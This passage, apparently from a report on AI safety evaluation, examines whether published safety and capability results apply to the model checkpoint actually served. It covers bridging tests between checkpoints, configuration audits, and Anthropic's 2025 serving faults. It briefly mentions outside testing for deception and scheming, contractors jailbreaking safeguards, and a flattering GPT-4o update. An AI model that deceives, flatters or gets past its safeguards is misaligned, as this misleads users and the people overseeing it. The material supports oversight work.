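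Roon's second point is stronger. If the tested checkpoint was far below a threshold, small improvements in following instructions would not have taken the released model across it, and the old result would still support the rating. Mowshowitz goes too far when he calls the cybersecurity result obsolete and says it "tells us nothing." But the gap between the result and the threshold has to allow for more than the extra training. METR, which tests how well models work on their own, found that o1 did about as well as people with two hours per task. It classed around 70% of the model's failures as probably spurious, for example because the model misused the tools METR had given it. The model was therefore probably more capable than its scores indicated, even before further training.

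Mowshowitz guessed from METR's stronger results that METR had the final model, but METR, like the other testers, had an earlier checkpoint. Even a careful reader who had just discovered the problem couldn't reliably tell which version produced which result.

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, published the following month, lists the checkpoints that OpenAI evaluated, including o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint, in a short section on the scope of testing. It warns that the production model's exact scores may vary with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. The list doesn't establish whether the results apply to the production model, but with a list like it, Mowshowitz would not have written his first draft.

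### Which checkpoint a published score comes from

Developers now often state a general rule about which checkpoint they evaluated, then list exceptions. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), every evaluation used "a near-final release checkpoint." "Near-final" could mean an hour or a month before the end of training, and the phrase doesn't specify what changed afterwards. For Grok 4.20, seven months later, xAI reported results on the final deployed checkpoint unless it said otherwise. The main exception was outside testing, for which xAI gave other organisations an early version to test its refusals and look for deception and scheming.

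Outside testers tend to get early versions because their work takes weeks, and the final weights may exist for only a few days before launch. Waiting for the final checkpoint would mean delaying the release or giving the testers almost no time. Early access also lets the developer fix problems the testers find, but each fix is another difference between the tested model and the released one.

Anthropic tests several checkpoints of each model. (Its cards call them "snapshots", a word that other providers use for released versions.) For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it tested multiple checkpoints with full safety training, multiple helpful-only checkpoints and the final release candidate. Some did better on chemical and biological tests, others on cybersecurity or autonomy. Anthropic's assessment of dangerous capabilities counted all the checkpoints' scores, and many of the published figures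 are the highest score from any checkpoint. For Opus 5, Anthropic again reported the highest score from any checkpoint on each automated chemical and biological test.

Using the highest score makes sense for a capability limit. If the best result from any checkpoint is below the limit, the released model probably is too, as long as the final candidate was among those tested. But a list of highest scores may not describe any single model, since the biology score could come from one checkpoint and the virology score from another. The highest score also tends to overstate capability slightly. If five checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 2.3 points above their true level. This makes a claim that a model is below a limit more cautious, but it can distort a comparison with a model that had fewer checkpoints tested.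 For a refusal rate, the cautious choice would be the lowest score.

The Opus 5 card makes two exceptions in which it uses test results from an early checkpoint to support a conclusion about the released model, and the two deserve different amounts of trust.

Anthropic tested Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards by attacking an earlier checkpoint. It says that its safeguards "generally operate equivalently across model snapshots" and that it is confident the results represent the final model. This is plausible because the classifiers and rules are mostly the same, but the results may not carry over if part of the defence is a probe like Fable 5's, which depends on the model's weights. Contractors at one company spent about 100 hours on the attacks and completed one task, using a prompt written for that task. Repeating 100 hours of human work for each checkpoint is impractical, but the developer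 can replay the successful prompt and the near misses on the final version in an afternoon, and rerun its automated attacker.

The other exception concerns biology. On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 at helping to develop novel weapons, partly because of a small experiment in which each model planned a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, where it produced no output for the last eight hours. The checkpoint kept getting stuck checking its own work.

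The reassurance here comes from the early checkpoint's failure, but later training might have fixed its tendency to get stuck in loops. Anthropic describes this tendency as a limitation of Opus 5 in general, so the released model may well share it. But Anthropic also says it hasn't run these experiments at scale, and three runs involving an unreleased checkpoint are weak evidence for ranking the released model below Mythos 5, especially when the automated tests don't show that order. Repeating the project with the final checkpoint would be an easy way to find out whether it still gets stuck in loops.

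The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also had early checkpoints of Opus 5, judged them about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small company networks with weak security. This result concerns what the model can do, so later training is less likely to invalidate it. A released model could have lost the skill, but a defender would be unwise to count on that.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

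In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April and offered only to selected partners. One test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The model couldn't finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

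AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of a model can change estimates of what frontier systems can do even without a new release.

The shared name misled people comparing models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so it looked equal to Mythos Preview to anyone using AISI's first result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and listed the two versions separately. The early checkpoint scored very close to GPT-5.5. The April version, which Anthropic's partners received, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded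 that people who saw no big difference from GPT-5.5 weren't necessarily wrong, since some of them were describing the early checkpoint.

Taken alone, AISI's results on The Last Ones don't show that the newer checkpoint was better. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, starts by assuming that the version made no difference. In that case the 9 successes fell among the 20 attempts by luck. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 succeeded. In 62,120 of them, the split between the two versions is at least as uneven as 3 to 6, so

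p = 62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Luck alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. If the early checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the change from 0 to 3 successes gives p ≈ 0.21. The wider set of benchmarks makes a real improvement quite likely, but someone with only the ten attempts per version couldn't have concluded that.

The attempts also don't show that the versions were equally good. A 95% interval for the difference on The Last Ones runs from about 12 points worse to 60 points better. Even if the second result had also been 3 of 10, it would not have shown that nothing had changed, because the interval would still have been very wide. Counting completed steps instead of finished attacks would give more information per attempt, because it would distinguish an attempt that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 5.

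### How many runs a bridging test needs

Suppose testers want to show that two versions with success rates near 50% are equivalent by Kaya's standard, which requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie within ±5 percentage points. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the new version is more than 5 points better and one to rule out that it is more than 5 points worse.

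The number of runs follows from how narrow that interval has to be. With n runs per version and a success rate of p, the measured difference has a standard error of

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured difference. Even if the versions are truly identical, the measured difference won't be exactly zero. In 90% of experiments it will be within 1.645 standard errors of zero. For the interval to fit inside the margin in 90% of experiments, there must be room for both distances:

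1.645 × SE + 1.645 × SE = 5 points, so SE ≈ 1.52 points

Solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 2,165

So the testers need about 2,200 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of showing that two identical versions are equivalent. The number depends heavily on the margin and the success rate:

| Success or compliance rate | Tolerated difference | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
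| 50% | ±20 points | about 140 |
| 50% | ±10 points | about 540 |
| 50% | ±5 points | about 2,200 |
| 10% | ±5 points | about 780 |
| 1% | ±0.5 points | about 8,600 |

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. At that limit, 2,200 attempts with each of two versions would use 440 billion tokens, and no one is going to run a bridging test that large. Long, expensive tests can therefore reveal a large change between checkpoints, but they can't realistically show that nothing changed.

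Tests with many short questions are much better for this purpose, because with paired prompts only the changed verdicts add to the uncertainty. If a share d of verdicts change, the number of questions is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × d / margin²

If two checkpoints disagree on 3% to 10% of questions, as Kaya found for 8-bit copies, a bridging test with a 5-point margin needs only about 130 to 430 questions. Checkpoints several weeks apart will probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so a small trial run should come first to estimate the disagreement rate, d.

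Many safety claims only require showing that the released version isn't worse than the tested one. A much safer released version then no longer counts as a failure, so the testers can drop one of the two tests. In the 50% example, this reduces the required sample size from about 2,200 to 1,700.

### Carrying a result over to the released model

In the invented case of Model K, outside testers examined the checkpoint from training step 396,000, but the developer released the weights from step 412,000. Suppose the testers found that a version without refusals scored 41% on a test of planning chemical attacks, below the developer's limit of 60%. Suppose they also found that K Chat, running on the earlier checkpoint, complied with 10 of the 2,000 requests in set T.

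**The developer first lists the differences between the tested and the released configurations.** For Model K, these are 16,000 more training steps (mostly on coding and following instructions), the conversion from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, and a new version of the system prompt. The classifier and the output filter are the same. If the developer no longer knows which system prompt the testers had, it lists that as a difference too. The baseline records for the two versions should make this step quick.

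**It then judges which way each difference biases the result.** The same difference can make one claim too optimistic and another too cautious:

| Difference | "It can't do X" | "It refuses Y" |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model further on general skills | Probably too optimistic | Could be wrong either way |
| The developer added refusal training | Usually still holds, if the test was without refusals | Probably too cautious |
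| The test version had no refusals | Cautious for the released product | Says nothing about refusals |
| The test ran without the classifiers | Cautious for the released product | Too cautious for the product |
| The released weights have lower precision | Usually still holds | Could be wrong either way |
| Customers get better tools or more thinking time | Too optimistic | Could be wrong either way |

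The most worrying cases are those where the product became more powerful after the assessment. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing made its safety assessment for a less powerful version of MCAS than the one it shipped. Official investigations followed two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. An assessment can be accurate for the weaker function and still be the wrong basis for approving the stronger one. Giving an AI model better tools or a higher effort setting at launch would be a similar change, even if the weights were the same as in the test.

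**The third step is a bridging test on both versions**, which has to measure the property in the claim or something close to it. For the refusal claim, the developer sends set T once to K Chat with the old weights and system prompt, and once to the released version. Both versions comply with the same 2 requests, only the released version complies with another 6, and only the old version complies with another 8. Using the formulas for paired prompts, the shift is −2/2,000, or −0.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.19 points. The 90% interval runs from −0.4 to +0.2 points. Under Model K's record, the whole interval must be below +0.5 points, so the testers' result carries over to the released version.

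Repeating the weapons test for the capability claim would require making a new version without refusals, so the developer instead gives both checkpoints 500 difficult but harmless questions about planning chemical work. On 45 questions, only the released version is right, and on 30, only the old one is. The released version therefore scores 3 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.7 points and an upper limit of about 5.8. The extra training seems to have helped a little with chemistry, though it was aimed at other skills.

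**Finally, the developer adds a margin or runs the original test again.** Adding 5.8 to the testers' 41% gives about 47%, below the limit of 60%. Even if the score rose twice as much on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, it would be about 53%. The testers' conclusion can stand, with a note about the margin. If they had measured 55%, the same shift could have put the released model over the limit, and the developer would have to rerun the weapons test on the new weights.

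Some differences require a new test whatever the bridging results are. One is a feature that the tested version didn't have, such as access to a laboratory's ordering system, because no earlier result covers it. Another is a fix for a jailbreak that the testers found. The developer has to try that jailbreak, and variations on it, against the released version, since a set of ordinary harmful requests probably wouldn't show whether the fix works.

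A bridging test is only possible if someone has kept the old version in working order, including its prompts, classifiers and serving software. Outside testers often keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them, in which case only the testers can run the comparison. It would make sense for a testing agreement to give them a day's access to the final checkpoint for this, even if the main testing has to happen weeks earlier. The developer should also set the margins before anyone sees the results, because almost any shift can start to look small once a launch date has been announced.

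The published card can then give the result with its origin: "Outside testers measured 41% on checkpoint e36b…91f0 at step 396,000. We estimate at most 47% for the released weights, based on a 500-question comparison." A configuration audit can check whether the files and test records match this statement, and any change after release needs a separate judgement.

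## Functional and physical configuration audits of a model release

A system card can describe every test accurately even when customers use a different build from the one tested. Before handing over a product, engineers check for such mismatches with a functional audit of the test evidence and a physical audit of the finished item. A model release needs both, because the functional audit can miss badly configured servers and the physical audit can miss a claim that nobody tested.

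### How engineers carry out the two audits

*MIL-HDBK-61A* covers the audits the US military holds when it buys equipment. AcqNotes' *Functional Configuration Audit*, which cites a later revision of the handbook, defines the functional audit in much the same way.

For the functional audit, the supplier brings a matrix that lists each requirement beside the test plan, procedure and result that verify it. If the supplier verified a requirement by analysis or demonstration, the matrix lists the relevant documents. The auditors also get the minutes of earlier audits and every request to deviate from the approved configuration. For software, they check that the test results come from the correct version.

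The physical audit requires an item in its production configuration. The supplier gives the exact serial numbers and provides the drawings, the minutes of the functional audit and free access to its build and test sites. The auditors check that the right parts are installed and marked, and that the item includes all approved changes. For software, the supplier must also show that it can rebuild an identical copy of the program from its stored source code. If the designers changed a part after the functional audit, the auditors check that the new part still meets the performance requirements.

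The functional audit normally comes first. NASA requires this order, but the handbook allows the two audits to run together for software, to save time and staff. The government and the supplier each provide a chairperson, and the two chairpersons lead small teams of specialists. A functional audit needs people who know the subjects in the specification, such as safety or human factors, and a physical audit needs experts in design, manufacturing and acceptance testing. NASA also says that auditors shouldn't be directly responsible for the software they audit, and suggests that small projects audit each other.

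A discrepancy goes through these steps:

1. The auditor who finds it writes down the document, the item, the requirement, the problem and a recommendation.
2. The team leader approves the write-up, rejects it or returns it for more analysis.
3. A panel led by the two chairpersons decides which problems to send to the supplier and gives each a control number.
4. The supplier answers, typically within hours. It can agree and propose a fix, supply information that resolves the problem, or dispute the finding.
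5. The panel closes the item or assigns an action with a due date, and both chairpersons sign.
6. The people responsible for the action later report that they have completed it, with objective evidence.

NASA also classes findings as major or minor, and expects someone to check afterwards that the correction worked. Such audits are meant to catch errors like the one that caused the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when a contractor's software supplied thruster data in imperial units instead of the metric units the specification required. One recommendation after the loss was to audit all data passing between NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the contractor for compliance with the specification.

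People may want to close audit items too early. DAU's *Technical Reviews and Audits*, guidance from the US military's university for procurement staff, warns that payments often depend on completing a review, which gives some participants a strong reason to call it complete. A launch date probably gives an AI developer a similar reason.

### Translating the audits to a model

Most of the procedure has a fairly direct equivalent in a model release, but each equivalent has a weakness:

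| In the handbook | In a model release | Where the translation strains |
|---|---|---|
| Performance specification | The developer's claims, each with a limit and a test | The claims cover only a small part of what the model can do |
| Matrix of requirements and results | One row per claim, including the configuration that the testers used | Results are rates with a margin of error |
| Drawings | The baseline record, with its hashes, prompts and settings | No document states what the weights should contain |
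| Serial numbers | The servers in use at a stated time | Settings can change during the audit |
| Rebuild from source code | A repeat of the conversion from the 16-bit checkpoint, with a comparison of hashes | A repeat of the training would cost too much and might give different weights |
| Chairpersons from the customer and the supplier | The release manager and someone from outside the release team | Customers of a hosted model rarely have a contract that gives them this role |

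A functional audit of an engine can cover every requirement in its specification, which describes everything the engine must do. Nobody can write such a specification for a chat model, since users can ask it anything, so a functional audit can check only some of the model's behavior. If OpenAI had audited its April 2025 update of GPT-4o against a list of claims that didn't mention flattery, the update could have passed. The audit certificate should therefore list the claims that the auditors checked and avoid the word "safe" on its own.

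An inspector can measure a turbine blade and reject it if its length doesn't match the drawing, but no drawing gives the correct value of each weight in a model. This limits the physical audit. Hashes can confirm that the served weights are the tested ones, but only a behavioural test can find a defect that both copies share.

Aviation engineers have the same problem with much smaller models. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft, points out that engineers can trace ordinary source code to functional requirements but can't directly trace a machine-learned design to them.

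### A functional audit of Model K

Suppose the developer of the invented Model K is preparing K Chat 5.3, which uses the same weights as version 5.2, and wants to add the claim that the app refuses at least 97% of requests for help with breaking into computer networks. Testers sent the app 2,000 such requests, called set U, and it refused 1,962, or 98.1%. The 95% interval runs from about 97.4% to 98.6%, so the result seems to support the claim.

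The auditor then compares the configuration in the test record with the release list. The testers used version 7 of the misuse classifier, but the release list names version 8, which the safety team finished after the test. The auditor has to check the other claims for the same problem:

| Claim | Evidence | Effect of the new classifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at least 97% of set U | 98.1% refused, with classifier version 7 | Could raise or lower the rate | Open |
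| Complies with fewer than 1% of set T, about chemical weapons | 0.4% complied with, using classifier version 3 | Could raise or lower the rate | Open |
| The weights score below 60% on planning chemical attacks, even without refusals | At most 47%, estimated from an outside test | None, because the claim doesn't rely on a classifier | Closed |

The write-up for the first item could read, "K Chat 5.3 must refuse at least 97% of set U. The result comes from classifier version 7, but version 8 ships. We recommend repeating the test with version 8 or shipping version 7."

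Version 8 may well be better, as the safety team may reply, but a classifier can improve on one subject and get worse on another, so the version number isn't evidence about set U. The item stays open until someone provides that evidence or the developer changes the release.

**Repeating the test is the most direct way to close the item.** The claim allows at most 60 of the 2,000 requests to go without a refusal, so the app must refuse at least 1,940 with version 8. With version 7, it failed to refuse 38. If the developer wants the whole 95% interval to lie at or above 97%, the app must refuse about 1,955.

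An analysis of the two classifiers might be enough, because the handbook doesn't require a complete new audit for an approved design change. The required check can range from an analysis of how similar the two designs are to a long test programme. Here, the developer could run both classifiers on the 2,000 saved requests and count those that version 7 caught but version 8 lets through. If there are 22 or fewer, the app could comply with all of them and still have at most 60 requests it didn't refuse, assuming it treats the other requests as before. K Chat chooses its words partly at random, so a count near 22 would still call for a new test.

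The developer could also ship version 7, or ship version 8 and leave the claim out of the system card until the test is done. It could approve a temporary deviation, which would permit the release but would not make a result from version 7 evidence about version 8.

### A physical audit of Model K

The physical audit compares the approved record with the servers that handle customer requests. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* recommends closing the action items from earlier reviews before the physical audit starts. For Model K, doing the server checks while the new classifier test runs would save time, as long as nobody signs off on the release before both are finished.

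The auditor gets a list of all servers from the developer and examines a random sample. The auditor should compute the hash of the weights from the files that each server loaded, because a label in the management software could be out of date. The auditor also reads the numerical precision, computes the hash of the system prompt, and records the classifier version and the routing table.

Suppose a share f of the servers has a fault. One randomly chosen server is free of it with probability 1 − f. If the fleet is large, the chance that all n servers in a sample are free of it is

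P(miss) = (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of including at least one faulty server, P(miss) can be at most 0.05. With f = 0.01, this gives

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the auditor has to examine 299 servers. The required number depends strongly on how rare the fault is, and is roughly 3 divided by f:

| Share of servers with the fault | Servers to examine for a 95% chance of catching it |
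|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A small fleet needs slightly fewer. If 10 of exactly 1,000 servers are faulty, examining 258 is enough.

The sample must be random, and the auditor must be able to recognise the fault. An auditor who samples 299 servers across three types of hardware is much less likely to find a fault that affects 1% of the servers of one type than one that affects 1% of all servers. To detect the first kind of fault with the same confidence, the auditor needs to sample 299 servers of each type.

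The results for K Chat 5.3 might look like this:

| Item | Approved record | On the 299 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Manifest hash 9f2c…a417 | Same on all |
| Precision | 8-bit weights, 16-bit cache | Same on all |
| System prompt | Version 13 | Version 12 on 3 servers |
| Misuse classifier | Version 8 | Same on all |
| Routing table | Flagged requests go to Model J, snapshot j-2026-03-02 | Same on all |

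The classifier passes the physical audit because version 8 is the version on the release list, although the functional audit has an open item about it. The system prompt fails because three of the 299 sampled servers (1.0%) still have version 12. The 95% interval for the whole fleet is about 0.2% to 2.9%. Correcting those three servers wouldn't close the item, since there are probably others outside the sample. The developer has to search the whole fleet for version 12 and find out why the update missed some servers.

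If all 299 sampled servers had matched, the auditor could have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the servers had such a fault at that time. The result would not cover changes made the next day. According to the handbook, even the records of military equipment gradually stop matching the equipment in service, because of unauthorised changes, overwork, carelessness and unfinished paperwork.

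### Anthropic's serving faults in August and September 2025

In the late summer of 2025, many users complained that Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems to three faults in the serving infrastructure and denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand. Nothing in it suggests that the weights changed, so customers who called the same model name were presumably reaching the same model, served incorrectly.

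The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router mistakenly sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests, about 0.8% of the model's total, to servers the company was preparing to handle up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many more, because the router tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

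The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers with Google's TPU chips. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight. The models occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or made obvious errors in code.

The third bug was harder to find. Anthropic rewrote the code that picks the next token, and the new code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. A fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. An older workaround had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic had removed it because it believed the rewrite made it unnecessary. The bug's behaviour also depended on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug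 on Claude Haiku 3.5, thought it had probably affected Opus 3, and couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late in the month. It deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The second fault lasted eight days. The third lasted about nine days on Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic didn't undo the change on Opus 3 until 12 September.

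Anthropic's public notices also show how hard it is to tell when an item is closed. A status notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September listed the first fault as resolved, with an end date of 4 September. According to the later postmortem, the fix reached all of Anthropic's own platform only by 16 September, and Amazon's Bedrock service by 18 September. On 12 September, Anthropic added to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the other fault in the notice had also affected Opus 3. Under the handbook's procedure, the first item would have stayed open until there was evidence that the fix had reached every platform.

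The two audits would have caught different parts of this:

| Fault | Functional audit | Physical audit |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Probably not, while it affected 0.8% of requests | Yes, if auditors traced requests to the servers that answered them |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | Only with a test that looks for stray characters or broken code | Only if the setting differed from the approved one |
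| Compiler bug | Only with tests on the affected chips and batch sizes | No, because the servers ran the code that Anthropic had approved |

None of the faults existed when Anthropic released these models, so release audits would have found nothing. The audits could have helped only if Anthropic had repeated the relevant parts after each change in August. Its engineers checked their changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried them on small groups of servers or users first, but the evaluations missed the problem. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first fault would also have been hard to see in an average score, which would have fallen by only 0.8 points even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer.

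Examining servers one by one would not have revealed the first fault either, because each server may have had the right configuration for its purpose. The auditor would have needed to send test requests and record which group of servers answered each. The formula for servers also works for requests, provided each request comes from a new session. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, 373 test requests give a 95% chance of catching at least one, and if 16% are misrouted, 18 are enough. The same chance would take 1,663 requests on Bedrock, where the misrouted share peaked at 0.18%, and about 750,000 on Google's Vertex AI, where it was below 0.0004%. Sending that many is hardly worthwhile for such a rare fault.

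Neither audit would help much with the compiler bug unless it included a comparison with a trusted reference. Anthropic's engineers made such a comparison with a short program that gave the wrong result on the TPUs but the right one on ordinary processors. A routine check would run the same inputs through the served model and a slower reference copy, then compare their next-token probabilities.

The case shows that serving faults can change a model's answers for weeks without an approved change to the model. The postmortem doesn't report whether refusal rates changed, so the case isn't evidence that users became less safe.

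### Aviation rules for trained and deployed models

In aviation, the proposed approval process already includes comparing the deployed model with the trained one. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the converted version that runs on the aircraft's or ground system's computers. EASA asks the company seeking approval to show that nothing important changed between the two.

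The company first states how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. It then identifies every conversion and optimisation made after training, along with the software and hardware used, and checks how each one affects behaviour. If an optimisation changes behaviour or performance, EASA doesn't treat it as part of installation, and the company has to take it back to the learning stage and verify it there. The company would have to do this, for example, with a 4-bit conversion that lowered the refusal rate by 20 percentage points.

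The company also lists the differences between the computers it used for training and those it used to verify the inference model, including their mathematical libraries, and assesses the possible effects. It can skip this step if it verifies all of the model's properties on the final hardware. Either way, it measures the inference model's performance on the test data and explains any difference in the metrics. It also tests the model with noisy inputs, under bad conditions and inside the complete system.

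For Model K, this would mean running sets T and U on the 8-bit version on the production servers and checking that its answers match those of the 16-bit checkpoint within a tolerance set beforehand. This check might also have exposed the compiler bug at Anthropic, if it had included the batch sizes that triggered the bug.

The fit with chat models is far from perfect. An aircraft component runs on known hardware in a fixed configuration, whereas Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips and often changes its serving software. Many chat models run on graphics processors, which EASA says existing hardware guidance doesn't account for, partly because their timing isn't fully predictable.

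The guidance is also not yet law. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. On 10 November 2025, the agency published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness for consultation, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

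The industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is also late or close to it. They aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists it as under development. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and it excludes functions whose failure could have the two most serious classes of consequence. Under the presentation's strict rule, a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A chat model that refuses 98.1% of harmful requests doesn't fit that rule well unless the requirement is a rate.

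Some developers already do part of this work. Daedalean, which develops machine-learning systems for aircraft, worked with the regulator, EASA, on *CoDANN II* (2021). The development process it describes includes a separate stage for verifying the inference model after training. This is a method, not a published audit of a system in service.

Anthropic says it has strict standards for equivalence between its hardware platforms. After the 2025 faults, it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This is close to a repeated functional audit, but Anthropic does it internally and didn't mention refusal rates in its promise. No developer or outside auditor seems to have published a full functional and physical audit of a hosted chat model.

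### Costs and benefits

The functional audit takes little work compared with the tests it examines. For Model K, one person could compare the claims with the test records in a day or two. Repeating set U takes 2,000 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each, or at most about 8 million tokens, far fewer than AISI allowed for a single attempt at its simulated network attack. The audit takes much more work when the open item concerns weeks of effort by human attackers, and a small bridging test is then usually the better choice.

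Most of the physical audit can be automated. A server can compute the hash of its weights when it loads them and abort startup if the hash is wrong, and software can compare prompts and classifier versions across the fleet every hour, so the developer doesn't need to sample servers. An outside auditor would still want a sample, or could test the checking system by placing an altered file on one server and seeing whether it triggers an alarm. Similarly, the handbook lets the government check a supplier's verification process instead of inspecting the product.

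Access is probably the greater drawback. An auditor who examines the servers may learn the score at which a classifier blocks a request, which would be useful to an attacker, and may come close to having access to the weights. Tracing customers' real requests would also raise privacy problems. Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the faults. Using test requests avoids most of the privacy problem, and an auditor can work on the developer's premises and take away only the results.

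How much a configuration audit helps depends on the claim. If the claim is that the weights can't do something dangerous even without safeguards, a wrong system prompt on 1% of servers hardly matters, and checking the hash of the weights is enough. If the claim is that the app refuses at least 97% of requests, and the measured rate is 98.1%, the margin is only 1.1 percentage points and the result depends on the classifier, the prompt and the router. An undetected mismatch could then make the claim false for some or all users.

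A chat product may change several times a week, so a full audit of every change would waste effort. A reasonable schedule would be both audits at each major release and a limited check after each change to a part that a claim relies on. The handbook advises a new physical audit when production moves to a new contractor, so a developer should also repeat that audit when it starts serving the model through another cloud company. Between releases, *Configuration Management Best Practices* (Duncan and Lager, 2014) recommends periodic checks of products in use against their current baseline. For a hosted model, those checks should run continuously, because faults can spread quickly. The first of Anthropic's faults grew from 0.8% to 16% of requests in 26 days.

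## Checking from outside whether the served model is the evaluated one

A configuration audit needs access to the provider's servers, which most people who rely on a safety claim will never get. A hospital or a university researcher can still read what the provider publishes and compare the service's answers with those of a known copy of the model. If the provider cooperates, they can also use attestation, in which a server's hardware signs a statement of the software and weights it is running. Reading documents is easiest, but readers have to trust whoever wrote them.

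### What the documents establish

The Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026, measures how much an outsider can learn from documents. It includes 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, safety evaluations and terms of service. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, on four other questions.

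One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. The evidence has more than 270 entries, including archived pages from up to a year earlier. Where all nine companies scored zero, the researchers searched for counterexamples. A co-author later checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the companies again, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree.

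OpenAI got the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, 8. These totals aren't much help in judging a particular safety claim, because a company can earn points for things like a long notice period before it retires a model. The individual answers are more useful:

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 of 9 |
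| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot that it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider trace an API answer to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms | 3 of 9 |

Most of these companies therefore publish real safety results without specifying which snapshot produced them. Anthropic is the exception, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Anthropic states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal checkpoints.

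OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several variants, with names such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Nothing in the card connects the two sets of names, so an auditor who calls the dated snapshot can't tell whether the published scores are for that version. OpenAI's usage policies don't identify the scored version either, because they apply to the whole service and not to a particular snapshot.

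OpenAI could fix the naming problem with one line in the card. Tracing an answer to its evaluation is harder, and the zero in the table depends on a strict reading of the question. A customer who calls Opus 4.7 gets the model's name back and can look up its card, but Abraham and Bucknall don't count this as tracing the answer. The returned name is only the provider's statement, and no public mechanism confirms that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match the evaluated ones. This standard is reasonable for verification, but documents alone could never meet it.

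Companies also document changes after release poorly. Eight of the nine have a changelog, but only three or four (the study gives both numbers) describe how individual versions' behaviour changed, and two flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

### The same model at different hosts

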